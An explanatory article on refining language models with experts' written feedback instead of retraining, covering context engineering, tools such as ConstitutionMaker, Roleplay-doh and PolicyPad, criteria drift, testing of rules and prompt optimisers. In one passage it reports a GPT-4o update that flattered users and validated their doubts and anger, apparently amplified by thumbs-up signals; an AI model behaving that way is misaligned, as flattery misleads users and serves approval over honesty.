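# Refining language model behaviour through expert feedback in words, without retraining

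## What does it mean to correct a language model in words without retraining it?

Correcting a language model in words means telling it in ordinary language what was good and what was wrong in an answer, and changing its later answers by changing the text it reads rather than retraining it. The approach matters most where only a trained person can see the mistake, so its advocates usually have in mind doctors, lawyers, therapists and other professionals with training and experience in their field.

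Suppose a paediatrician asks a model how much of a certain antibiotic to give a four-year-old. The model asks for the child's weight and then states a dose. The paediatrician replies that the model was right to ask for the weight, because children's doses depend on it, but wrong to give a dose before checking kidney function. She explains that the kidneys clear this drug, so it can build up to a harmful level in a child whose kidneys work poorly. Her comment may improve only this answer, or every later answer about drugs of this kind, depending on where someone puts it.

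### Weights, context and a formula

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its weights and its context determine which tokens it produces. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, any notes that software has fetched, and the request itself. Whoever deploys a model usually opens the context with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions for every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, does this in its own apps and periodically edits the text to improve the answers. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while people correct it.

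Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, start from the standard probabilistic description of such a model. Let x be the request, c the rest of the context and θ (theta) the weights. The model then draws its answer y from a probability distribution, token by token:

p(y | x, c; θ) = p(y₁ | x, c; θ) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, c; θ) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, c; θ) × …

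The separation of x from c follows *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures the influence of a preceding text by comparing the model's probabilities with and without it. Feedback in words likewise changes only the context, replacing c with c′ and leaving the weights θ unchanged, so its whole effect is the difference between p(y | x, c; θ) and p(y | x, c′; θ). Removing the added text restores the original distribution exactly.

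In the dosing case, c′ contains the paediatrician's comment, which makes a question about the kidneys more probable as the next sentence but does not guarantee it. The unchanged weights still determine how the model processes the comment and whether its output follows it. The context also has a maximum length, so the comment must share limited space with other material. Mei and colleagues divide the context into instructions, outside knowledge, descriptions of tools, memory of earlier interactions, the current state of the user or the world, and the request.

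In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, corrected a model's behaviour first by changing its written instructions and then by replacing its weights. The model, a newly trained version of GPT-4o, flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On the Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's own staff wrote the prompt correction, and they evidently did not think it was enough to justify keeping the new weights.

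### Four places where a correction can act

The paediatrician's comment can enter the context in four ways, which differ in how long its effect lasts and which users it reaches. The fourth uses an external memory, a store of written lessons kept outside the model. Software selects the relevant lessons and adds them to the context.

| Where the correction acts | What happens to the comment | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
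|---|---|---|---|
| The current answer | The model rewrites its dosing advice with the comment in view | One answer | The paediatrician and this patient |
| The rest of the session | The comment stays in the conversation while she asks about other children | Until the session ends or the software condenses it | The same paediatrician |
| A standing instruction | Someone writes a rule about kidney function into the system prompt or an instruction file | Until someone edits the rule | Everyone whose conversations begin with that text |
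| An external memory | Software stores a note and fetches it when a similar question comes up | Until someone changes or deletes the note | One user or a whole team, depending on who shares the store |

In *System-Level Natural Language Feedback*, Yuan, Cho and Weston (2024) draw the main distinction between feedback that refines a specific example and feedback that changes the whole system. Turning the first kind into the second takes work, because somebody has to rewrite a remark about one child and one antibiotic as a principle, a general rule in words.

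To correct a single answer, a user usually replies to it and asks for a refinement, or second attempt. *In-Place Feedback* proposes instead that the user edit the faulty passage inside the model's answer and the model generate a revised response from the edited text.

A correction given only in conversation may not last as long as the user expects. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a manual page for the programming tool Claude Code, warns that an instruction given only in the chat may disappear when the tool compacts a long session. The project's main instruction file survives because the tool rereads it from disk.

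The authority of a standing instruction depends on the position of the person who writes it. Claude Code keeps separate instruction files for an organisation, a project team and an individual, and individuals cannot switch off the organisation's file. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. A paediatrician using a hospital's chatbot is a user, so her correction ranks below what the hospital's software team wrote in the system prompt, even if she knows far more about the medical question.

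A stored note affects the model only when it is loaded into the context. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a session and opens more detailed notes on demand. ChatGPT keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, but the details it draws from past chats can change over time as the system updates what is useful to remember. Loading a note doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic describes its instruction files and memory notes as "context, not enforced configuration", and advises anyone who needs to block an action with certainty to use a separate program. In the dosing case, that would be prescribing software that rejects an order without a kidney result.

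### What a comparison leaves out

The usual way to bring human judgement into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the model's weights. People judge the model's answers, typically by comparing or scoring them, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes the standard method, in which a judge picks one of two complete answers and gives no reason. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* that such judgements are easy to collect but make it hard to work out which part of an answer led to the judgement.

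A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. If the paediatrician prefers the answer that asked about the kidneys, her choice doesn't show whether the reason was that question, the answer's length or its tone. Only further comparisons in which these features vary independently can show that. OpenAI had a partly similar problem with GPT-4o. The new version's training included an added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company thinks this probably amplified the model's flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the model was right to agree with the user or merely pleased them by agreeing. *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017) argued that a sentence is a much stronger signal than a number because it can point to the mistake and suggest how to correct it.

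Researchers say that this kind of feedback works at the semantic level, meaning that it acts through what the words mean. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, adapts a training method called GRPO to work this way. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, and computes each answer's "advantage", which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of five are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct answer gets about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82, and GRPO uses these numbers to update the model's weights. The training-free version replaces the numerical advantage with a short written lesson. A model whose weights stay fixed summarises the same five answers, works out why some succeeded and others failed, and writes the lesson. It then adds the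 lesson to a list in its context, or uses it to revise or delete an existing entry.

Feedback in words can also be used to train a model's weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts natural language among the forms that feedback in RLHF can take, and the study of text spans trains a model on highlighted passages with reasons attached. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) samples two answers from the same model, one with a judge's comments in the context, then trains the model to do as well without the comments.

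### Why people choose it

Correcting a model in words is attractive partly because it doesn't require access to the weights. A hospital that rents a model through a company's service does not hold them, but it can nearly always add text. The correction can also be cheap. The Tencent team's method learned from 100 mathematics problems for about $18, using feedback from the model itself and a set of known answers. With this method, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion weights, improved from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems. Lessons that the model made up without working through the problems gave no gain.

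The team compares its $18 cost with training runs that cost $10,000 or more and scored lower. This overstates the method's advantage, because the expensive runs trained much smaller models, and the large model used with the $18 method outscored them before it had learned any lessons. Among models with 32 billion weights, training improved scores far more. One of the $10,000 runs raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 67.0% on the 2024 problems, while written lessons raised the similar Qwen3-32B from 29.1% to 33.5%. The cheaper method makes sense for someone who already has a strong model and few examples, but these results are much weaker evidence that written lessons can replace training.

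People also value corrections they can read and undo. Claude Code's notes are plain text files that anyone with access can open, edit or delete. Corrections are harder to inspect and remove in consumer products. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary of what the system remembers may omit details, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. It also warns that a newer memory feature in OpenAI's healthcare workspaces falls outside the agreement that covers patient data, so users should not enter such data when using it. A clinician's correction that mentions the child by name would therefore be a privacy problem there, regardless of its medical content.

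A correction given in words can take effect without waiting for a new round of training. It may still be used in training later, since stored corrections make good training material. For example, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, so a comment given in the context can later affect the weights.

### From remembered corrections to verbal reinforcement learning

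Programs that learn from an expert's remarks are older than language models. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) traces its approach to Randall Davis's 1977 research on acquiring new inference rules through dialogue, and to Roger Schank's idea, from the early 1980s, of memories recalled when something fails. GPT-3, the model used in the system, might answer "wood" when asked for a word similar to "good", because it took the question to be about sound. MemPrompt had the model state its understanding of each question alongside its answer, so that users could correct misunderstandings. The software stored each question and its correction in a growing table, and attached the correction to similar questions later.

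On questions about words, GPT-3 interpreted 37% of the requests correctly without the memory and 98% with it. When the prompt was filled with the most recent corrections, relevant or not, the figure was 80%. Moral judgements were harder, with accuracy rising from 48.3% to 60.0% when the feedback named a category such as loyalty or harm, and from 34.4% to 45.2% when it was a freely worded phrase. These are large gains, but a program took the feedback from labels already attached to the data, rather than a person typing it. The design also didn't require expertise, since users can know what they meant to ask without knowing the answer. The paediatrician's comment is different because it concerns whether the answer was safe.

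The term "verbal reinforcement learning" dates from 2023, when it described agents that write reflections on their own failures. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) widens it to any method in which feedback in words shapes what a model does, and sorts these methods by when the words take effect. A grounding signal defines the task before work begins, by stating goals and what counts as success. Deliberative feedback guides the model's reasoning while it works, without changing the weights. A learning signal changes the weights and so affects all later use. Preference training is in this last group, and the survey calls it the "maximal compression" of verbal feedback because it reduces a judgement to a single number.

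Correction without retraining falls mostly under deliberative feedback, which, according to the survey, lasts for a single episode unless a memory extends it. But once the paediatrician's comment has become a rule in a system prompt, it is in place before any question arrives and helps define a good answer, which looks more like grounding. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that several methods play more than one role.

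### Who gives the feedback

The survey does not classify methods by the source of the feedback, on the grounds that the same words have different effects depending on when the model receives them. But the source matters a great deal for judging what experts can achieve, and studies use at least five sources.

A human expert can notice what an answer left out and explain why it matters, but expert time is expensive. An ordinary user knows what they wanted but often cannot tell whether the answer is correct. Another model, or the same one again, can comment on thousands of answers at little cost, but according to Tayal and colleagues, self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it criticises. An exact checker, such as a program that runs software tests or compares a result with a known answer, is dependable when a right answer exists in advance, but much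 professional work has no such answer. Researchers can also take a recorded professional decision, such as the dose a hospital pharmacist finally approved, and have a program or a model turn the difference between it and the model's answer into a comment. The record shows what the expert decided but often not why, and the decision may have depended on facts that nobody wrote down.

The label "expert" in papers can be misleading. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), which trains models on written critiques, the "expert" is itself a model, and the researchers gave it the correct actions and the evaluation criteria in advance. When they withheld that information, the trained models' success fell by 7.5% on average. When they kept it but cut the critic's detailed instructions to a minimum, most of the performance remained. Much of the critic's expertise therefore came from this information,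 which a paediatrician deciding on a dose does not have.

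## How do experts' praise and criticism become rules for the model?

The paediatrician in the dosing case has no answer key. She has read one answer, approved of one thing in it and objected to another. Before her feedback can change later answers, someone has to turn it into a principle, add the principle to the model's context and test whether it works.

Several research groups have built tools for this, all following much the same loop. Someone chooses cases that resemble real use, and the model answers them. The expert comments on the answers. A person, or more often a language model, rewrites each comment as a principle, and software adds it to the prompt. The model then answers the same cases again, and the expert keeps, rewords or deletes the principle depending on the new answers. The choice of cases limits the comments and therefore the principles. For example, if no case involves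 a drug that the kidneys clear, a paediatrician will have no occasion to mention kidneys.

### Wording the rule

The rewriting step decides how far a correction will reach. The paediatrician's comment, which praised the question about weight and objected to the missing kidney check, could become any of these rules:

| Version | Rule in the prompt | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Be careful about the kidneys when you advise on medicines. | The model adds a general warning and may still state a dose |
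| Over-specific | When someone asks about this antibiotic for a four-year-old, ask for a kidney test result. | A question about a six-year-old, or about a similar drug, falls outside the rule |
| Well-conditioned | Before you state a child's dose of any drug that the kidneys clear, ask for the child's weight and kidney function. If nobody knows the kidney function, do not state a dose. | The rule covers other children and other drugs of this kind, and leaves alone drugs that the body removes in another way |

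The reason she gave, that the kidneys clear this drug, determines which drugs the rule covers. If she had said only "check the kidneys first", the rule's writer would have had to guess whether she meant this antibiotic, all antibiotics or all medicines. The rule mentions weight because of her praise. The final sentence of the well-conditioned rule goes beyond what she said. She did not explain what the model should do when there is no result, and she might not want to wait for one if the infection is urgent, so someone has to ask her. The rule also relies on the model to know which drugs the kidneys clear.

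Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) call rules of this form "conditional principles" in *ConstitutionMaker*. The Google Research team had eight designers and engineers write rules for chatbots of their choice, then sorted the 79 results. Unconditional principles apply at every turn. They set the chatbot's personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), keep it to one subject or set the form of its answers, such as a 20-word limit. Conditional principles apply only in certain circumstances, which may depend on the whole conversation, the user's latest message or what the chatbot is about to do. The kidney rule depends on two of these, since it applies when the model is about to state a dose and the model must check the conversation to see whether the user has already supplied the result.

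Petridis and colleagues later saw both kinds of bad wording when they watched people write rules. One participant told a meal-planning chatbot to "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences". He wanted it to ask about preferences and allergies before proposing a plan, but rules this vague often left the answers unchanged. Another participant liked that a travel chatbot asked about his budget before suggesting destinations, and this praise became the rule "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options". The chatbot then asked only about the budget. Similarly, a rule about kidneys that left out weight could stop the model from asking the question about weight that the paediatrician liked.

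When a model does the rewriting, it can also add things that the expert never said. *RLBFF* (2025) extracts principles from people's written feedback and uses them to train models. In their first spot checks, its developers found that the extracting model frequently invented principles, so they changed the prompt to make the model cite the passage that supported each one. The same precaution would suit the paediatrician's rule, because the instruction about unknown kidney function would have no clear passage to cite and would stand out as an addition.

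Experts can also review rules that a model has drafted from its own knowledge rather than from their comments. In *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), a study of software configuration, specialists checked 61 such drafts. They accepted 47, modified eight, rejected one and were unsure about five. Reviewing a list of rules is probably quicker than commenting on answers one at a time, but the experts don't see how each rule affects an answer.

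### Kudos, critique and rewrite

ConstitutionMaker collects feedback and turns it into principles on a single screen. The user describes a chatbot's purpose and starts talking to it. At each turn the tool shows three candidate answers, and the user can give any of them kudos (praise with a reason), a critique (criticism with a reason) or a rewrite (editing the answer into a better one). For kudos and critiques, a language model proposes three possible reasons, and the user picks one or types another. In a further prompt, the model uses that reason and the conversation so far to write a specific, usually conditional principle. After a rewrite, the model first describes how the two versions differ and then infers a principle from the difference. The tool adds the principle to the chatbot's prompt, and the user can rewind the conversation to see new answers.

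Petridis and colleagues tested the tool with 14 people in a within-subject study, meaning that every participant used both versions under comparison. Each spent 20 minutes writing rules with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a plain version that showed one answer at a time and left the user to write rules unaided. One chatbot planned holidays and the other planned meals. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of tool and chatbot. Participants wrote an average of 6.78 principles per chatbot with ConstitutionMaker and 4.42 with the plain version, and 12 of the 14 preferred ConstitutionMaker. They also rated both versions from 1 to 7:

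| Participants' rating | ConstitutionMaker | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| My rules can guide the bot effectively | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| Turning feedback into rules was easy | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| I could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| I had to work hard mentally | 3.00 | 5.21 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The ratings for how diverse the rules were did not differ significantly.

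These large differences in how the work felt are weak evidence that the chatbots improved, because the people who had just written the rules also judged them, and nobody else compared the chatbots' answers. The number of rules doesn't measure quality either, especially as the researchers had encouraged everyone to write at least ten. The plain version lacked both the alternative answers and the help with wording, so the study can't show which made the difference. The participants were designers, software engineers, data scientists and user researchers at a large technology company, all with some experience of writing prompts. The team chose holidays and food as topics because most people know something about them. They did not test how well the tool would serve experts in their own field, which they left to later work.

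### What praise added

People using the plain version mostly wrote rules when the chatbot did something wrong. One explained that if it was already doing the right thing, "it doesn't need a rule from me". With ConstitutionMaker, participants usually read the three candidate responses, picked the best and praised it if it had a quality their rules didn't mention yet. They criticized responses when they disliked all three. Of the 95 rules written with the tool, 40 came from praise, 28 from criticism and 13 from rewrites, and participants typed the other 14 themselves.

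Praise is useful because a model's answers vary between attempts. One participant, who had said earlier that she was travelling with young children, asked for hikes near Denali, in Alaska. Only one of the three candidate answers mentioned that its hikes suited young children. She praised it, and her praise became a principle that the chatbot should take earlier information into account in its recommendations. If she had seen only one of the other two answers, she might have found nothing wrong with it. A single acceptable answer doesn't show how often the model will produce a better one. Basing a principle on the best of several answers makes the good behaviour more likely next time. If the dosing model asks for weight in only some of its answers, the paediatrician's approval of those answers is a reason to add that question to the rule.

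Participants rarely explained their praise in their own words. In 37 of the 40 cases they chose a reason the model had suggested, whereas they typed their own reason for 20 of the 28 critiques. Praising therefore mostly meant recognising a good explanation, which is quick but depends on which explanations the model suggests. A paediatrician might pick "asks for relevant details before answering" from a list when she specifically valued the question about the child's weight. The study shows that people gave a lot of praise when it was easy to give, and that their praise produced rules they would probably not have written otherwise. It did not test a version of the tool that lacked only the kudos button, so it is unknown whether those rules improved the chatbots more than further criticism would have done.

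### Checking that the model follows its rules

A well-worded rule in the prompt can still fail, because the model has to notice when it applies and then act on it. Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Roleplay-doh*, ran into this problem with simulated patients, on whom novice counsellors can practise. An experienced counsellor chats with a patient played by OpenAI's GPT-4 and gives kudos, critiques and rewrites, as in ConstitutionMaker. A language model turns these into principles. In one example from the tool's instructions, a patient cheers up as soon as the counsellor says something encouraging. The criticism that encouragement rarely works so fast becomes a rule that the patient should respond to encouragement with hesitation.

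In a pilot, six peer counsellors built patients in this way. Four of the researchers then talked to four of the patients and rated 276 replies on how well they followed the principles and suited the conversation. They found 55 (20%) less than satisfactory. Some replies failed because there were many rules or because one rule combined several demands. In others, the model applied a conditional rule at the wrong moment, for example by showing hesitation when nobody had offered encouragement. A few broke no rule but sounded odd, such as "Hi" in the middle of a conversation.

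The team's remedy was to have the model check each draft reply before the user sees it. First the model rewrites each principle as short yes/no questions, splitting any rule that makes several demands, and adds a few questions about whether the reply makes sense in the conversation. Then it answers each question about its draft with yes, no or "not applicable". If any answer is no, it writes a new reply. For the dosing rule, the questions might be whether the draft states a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear and, if so, whether the user has supplied the child's weight and kidney function. For a drug that the liver clears, the right answer would be "not applicable", and the draft would stand. But GPT-4 both wrote and checked the drafts, so if it doesn't know how the body clears a drug, it will probably make the same mistake at both stages.

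To test the step, the researchers took 40 moments at which GPT-4 was known to have gone wrong and had three expert counsellors rank the replies produced with and without it. By majority vote, the checked reply followed the principles better in 35% of cases and worse in 5%. The other 60% were ties, so the step usually brought no visible improvement even on known failures. The share of awkward replies fell from 15% to 2.5%. On 50 moments picked at random, where there was less to repair, the checked reply did better in 14% and worse in 4%. A cruder version, in which the model reviewed and rewrote its reply against the whole list of principles at once, rarely improved the reply, even on the known errors. Breaking the rules into questions and adding the general ones seems to account for much of the improvement.

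The main study tested whether experts' principles made the simulated patients more realistic. Twenty-five people with experience in mental health support, from peer counsellors to licensed therapists, each described a difficult case from their past. They talked for 10 minutes to a patient that had only this description, then for 30 minutes to one they could also correct through principles. They created 123 principles, with a median of five per patient, and had to edit 11.4% of them by hand. On a seven-point scale, they rated the corrected patient 0.80 points higher than the first for authenticity, up from 5.24, and 0.76 points higher for resemblance to the real case.

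The creators knew which patient used their rules, and it always came second. Louie and colleagues therefore showed transcripts to five counsellors without revealing which version was which. These judges' ratings showed smaller gains, of 0.31 points for authenticity and 0.39 for readiness as a training partner. Their ratings of how far the patient challenged the counsellor did not differ significantly between versions, even though much of what the creators had tried to add was difficult behaviour. The judges also agreed poorly with each other about which version was better. One found a corrected patient formulaic, although its creator thought it talked like a real person. The judges came from the group of 25 creators and made 125 comparisons of 25 pairs between them, so each apparently rated their own patients too. Despite these weaknesses, this is better evidence than ConstitutionMaker provides,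 because the feedback came from people with relevant experience and other practitioners rated the results blind.

### Experts who write rules together

Professionals rarely write their rules alone. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) first observed nine clinical mental health experts drafting rules for how a model should respond to people asking about their mental health. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers ran 19 workshops over 15 weeks in early 2024. The experts sorted example questions into categories, proposed rules and voted on them. The examples helped them work out what the model should do. After reading a message that mentioned dark thoughts, one expert pointed out that the model should ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had.

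The workshops lacked the later part of the loop because the experts had no model that followed their draft. For example, they agreed that the model should not play down a user's feelings. This technique can help when a clinician uses it, but the experts thought a model would misjudge it. They could not see what effect the rule had, and one of them remarked that a rule that seems good may have unforeseen consequences. They also spent a lot of time on exact wording, which several regretted.

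PolicyPad, the tool that followed, lets a small group write its rules, called a policy, in a shared document while a model follows the current draft. Example conversations appear beside the text. Anyone can bring one into the document, where the group can edit the model's answer together. A language model then suggests a rule that would have produced the edited answer. When someone saves a version, the model answers every example again. The tool also checks the draft against standards for good rules, such as clear language and a basis in professional practice.

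Feng and colleagues evaluated PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten from mental health and twelve from law, working in eight groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting rules with PolicyPad and 25 with a baseline. The baseline had the same shared editor and the same model following the draft, but no built-in examples, suggested rules or list of standards. One task concerned the model's conversational tone and the other firm limits on what it may do.

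The groups wrote 40 novel rules with PolicyPad (51.9% of their rules) and ten with the baseline (18.2%). A rule counted as novel if it added an idea, consideration or procedure missing from OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, and principles that legal experts had drawn up in earlier research. A language model first selected the rules that met all three definitions of novelty it was using, and two members of the research team then decided which of those were novel. The two agreed only moderately at first (Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.41) and settled their differences by discussion.

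Like the kidney rule, many of the new rules had the model ask questions before answering. One group of lawyers wanted the model to find out which jurisdiction a user lives in before giving a full response. Another proposed that it answer "what can I do" questions and refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. A mental health group told the model to explain early that the conversation was not confidential, and then ask whether the user had questions about that.

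When groups rated each other's policies, the two tools did not differ significantly in how important the raters found the contents or how far they agreed with them, so the novel rules were not necessarily better. Some of the novelty may also have come from PolicyPad itself, which suggested rules after experts edited an answer, while the baseline made no suggestions. The experts accepted every rule suggested this way, and one said the suggestions were useful even when they weren't quite right.

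The study did not measure whether the model behaved better, because nobody scored the answers produced under the two sets of rules. The experts watched the model's answers change as they worked, and one lawyer said at the end that everything the group had discussed was visible in them, but both tools let experts experiment this way. PolicyPad shows that experts can write rules that model developers had not thought of, and that examples probably help them do it. It did not test how those rules affect people who ask for advice.

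### From single comments to criteria for a whole system

If every comment produces its own rule, the list soon becomes repetitive. One user of Roleplay-doh kept giving the same criticism because the patient kept repeating a mistake, and each time the tool generated another, nearly identical rule. A hospital might collect thirty comments on dosing answers, some about kidney function, others about allergies or other medicines the child is taking. Thirty rules would take up space in the context and be harder for the model to satisfy all at once.

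The system-level approach of Yuan, Cho and Weston turns comments on single outputs into a small number of criteria for the whole system. People read across the comments with help from a language model and base the criteria on the complaints that recur. They use the criteria to score outputs and also include them in the prompt for refining responses. Yuan and colleagues applied the method to a chatbot's search queries and replies, using comments from people who had talked with it rather than from domain experts. The criteria improved refinement, and adding a comment on the particular answer improved it further. Comments written by people also led to better-grounded refinements than comments from GPT-3.5 did.

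The thirty comments on the dosing answers might reduce to one criterion, that the model must obtain every fact about the patient that affects the dose before stating one. This covers allergies as well as kidney function, and it would also catch omissions that nobody has complained about yet. But it is close to the vague rule, because it doesn't specify which facts matter for this antibiotic, and a model that already knew them would not have needed correcting. It makes sense to keep the specific rules under the criterion as examples, each with the comment it came from.

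Grouping complaints also helps to decide which ones deserve a rule. An expert in the OpenAI workshops informally described the test as seeing the same mistake "over and over". A remark made once may reflect an unusual patient or an unusual expert. Experts also sometimes contradict each other, which is a separate problem. Programs can do much of the sorting and rewriting once there are enough corrections.

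### Criteria that shift as experts read

The loop assumes that the expert knows what a good answer looks like. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people partly work this out while they grade. They watched nine software professionals, not domain experts, use a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. The model's task was to list well-known people and things mentioned in 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called "criteria drift".

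The drift took two forms. Participants added criteria when they met a new type of bad answer, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to suit what the model tended to produce. Two participants first rejected any list with an entry that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often such entries appeared, they decided that most entries being proper nouns was enough. One of the two also said twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said.

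Adding a criterion usually helps. After twenty dosing answers the paediatrician may notice that the model never asks about allergies, which she had not thought to mention. Reinterpreting an existing criterion is riskier. If most of the answers fail to ask for a kidney result, she may begin to accept those that at least mention the kidneys, and her standard will have moved towards the model's habits. Or she may have been too strict at first and now realise that an otherwise healthy child on a short course doesn't need the test. No one could tell from her grades alone which had happened, so she needs to write down why the criterion changed and then regrade the earlier answers under the new one.

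Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, confirmed the drift with domain experts. They had specialists and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching write criteria twice, once after seeing only the question and again after seeing the model's answer. After seeing the answer, both groups tended to write criteria about features it contained. The specialists often wrote their fact-based criteria, which aimed to prevent misconceptions, from the question alone.

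This matters for the kidney check, because the fault was an omission. An expert who reads the answer first may comment on the dose, tone and layout without thinking of the missing test. But several of Shankar's participants wished they had looked at outputs before choosing criteria, and one suggested reading at least twenty. To combine the two approaches, the paediatrician can spend a few minutes listing what a safe answer must contain, then read a batch of answers and revise the list.

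Experts may put up with only so much rereading. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teaching staff. The teaching consultants who served as experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and struggled when the developers asked them to design evaluation criteria. The team fine-tuned its model as well as writing criteria for it, but it asked much the same of the experts as a loop that changes only the prompt would.

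### Testing a rule before relying on it

If the paediatrician tests a new rule by asking her original question again, even the over-specific rule in the table would pass, since it describes exactly that question. She can distinguish it from the well-conditioned rule only by using questions that played no part in writing the rule, so the loop needs a held-out test. The test should include questions about an older child, another drug that the kidneys clear, and a drug that the liver removes, for which demanding kidney results would be a mistake. If she rewords the rule because the model fails one of these questions, she should replace that question with a new one, since it has now helped to shape the rule.

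A rule that often fails can still pass a small test. If a rule fails on a fraction f of real questions, the chance that it passes all n independent test questions is (1 − f)ⁿ. Groups using PolicyPad had five examples for each task. A rule that fails on 45% of real questions has a 5% chance of passing all five, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. With 30 questions, a rule that fails on about 10% of real questions has roughly the same chance of a perfect score, and with 300, so does one that fails on about 1%. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, which is hard to guarantee when an expert makes them up.

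A model's answers to the same question also vary by chance. A model that omits the kidney check in one answer out of five will pass a single rerun 80% of the time but will pass ten in a row only 11% of the time, so testing a safety rule requires several answers to each question.

A second danger is that a new rule spoils something that used to work. One participant in the ConstitutionMaker study wanted more hotels to choose from and told the chatbot to give at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decision and told it to give only one. Each rule suited the moment when he wrote it, but the chatbot then alternated between them. A regression test guards against this by having the model answer a collection of questions it already answers well again after every change to the rules. When an expert praises an answer, it can go into the collection with her reason for approving it. The dosing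 test would include questions on which the model already asked for weight, to check that it still does so after the kidney rule is added. When the expert's criteria shift, some stored answers may no longer count as good, so she has to review them before using them again.

Neither test is much use without a record of each version of the rules. If an answer gets worse after four rules change, someone needs to be able to restore the earlier text and add the changes back one at a time to find the cause. The record should hold the wording of each rule, the comment behind it, the name of the person who approved it and the test results for that version. PolicyPad does part of this by saving each version of the policy and rerunning the examples, although these are the same examples the experts used while writing it. The record should also name the model because, as Shankar and colleagues point out,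 a provider can replace the model behind a service, and rules that worked with the old one then need testing again.

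## How do programs turn many corrections into a better prompt?

A clinician with thirty comments can sort them into rules by hand. With three hundred, a hospital would probably want a prompt optimiser, a program that rewrites a prompt repeatedly, guided by errors or comments, and keeps the versions that score better. The model that answers the questions stays frozen. Most optimisers follow roughly these steps:

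```
start with a prompt
repeat for several rounds:
    run the prompt on a batch of cases
    collect the errors and any comments on them
    have a model diagnose what in the prompt led to the errors
    have a model write several edited prompts
    score the old and new prompts on separate cases
    keep the best one
test the final prompt once, on cases that played no part so far
```

Suppose a hospital has 40 questions about children's doses. It uses eight as this round's batch and 20 for scoring, and saves 12 for the final test. The current prompt produces acceptable answers to five of the eight. The paediatrician comments on the other three: two gave a dose but included no question about the kidneys, and one didn't account for an allergy. A model attributes these failures to the lack of an instruction to collect facts that affect the dose, and proposes three edits to the prompt.

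| Prompt | Acceptable answers out of 20 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Current prompt | 12 |
| Adds a kidney check for drugs that the kidneys clear | 15 |
| Adds the kidney check and a question about allergies | 17 |
| Adds a full medical history before any answer | 13 |

The program keeps the version with the kidney check and the allergy question and starts the next round from it. Having the model ask for a full history would catch every omission, but it would also question parents who only wanted to know how to store a syrup.

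Testing three new prompts on 20 questions each round produces 60 new answers, or 600 over ten rounds. Few experts would read that many to decide which are acceptable, so at this stage programs usually score the answers automatically.

### Textual gradients

Engineers train a neural network by calculating a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. They then move the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea to prompts. In its method, ProTeGi, a language model reads the current prompt and a few cases where that prompt failed, then writes reasons why the prompt could have led to the mistakes. These reasons are called the "textual gradient". The model then edits the prompt to fix the problems and paraphrases the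 edited versions.

ProTeGi keeps the four best prompts after each round and develops all of them, a technique called beam search. To reduce testing, it scores candidates on small random samples and tests the promising ones more. The researchers tried it on four classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech or attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules. It improved on engineers' quickly written prompts by 15.3% on average. It did only 3.9% better than a search that generated variations without any criticism, so most of the gain did not depend on the criticism. Scores on test cases peaked after about three rounds.

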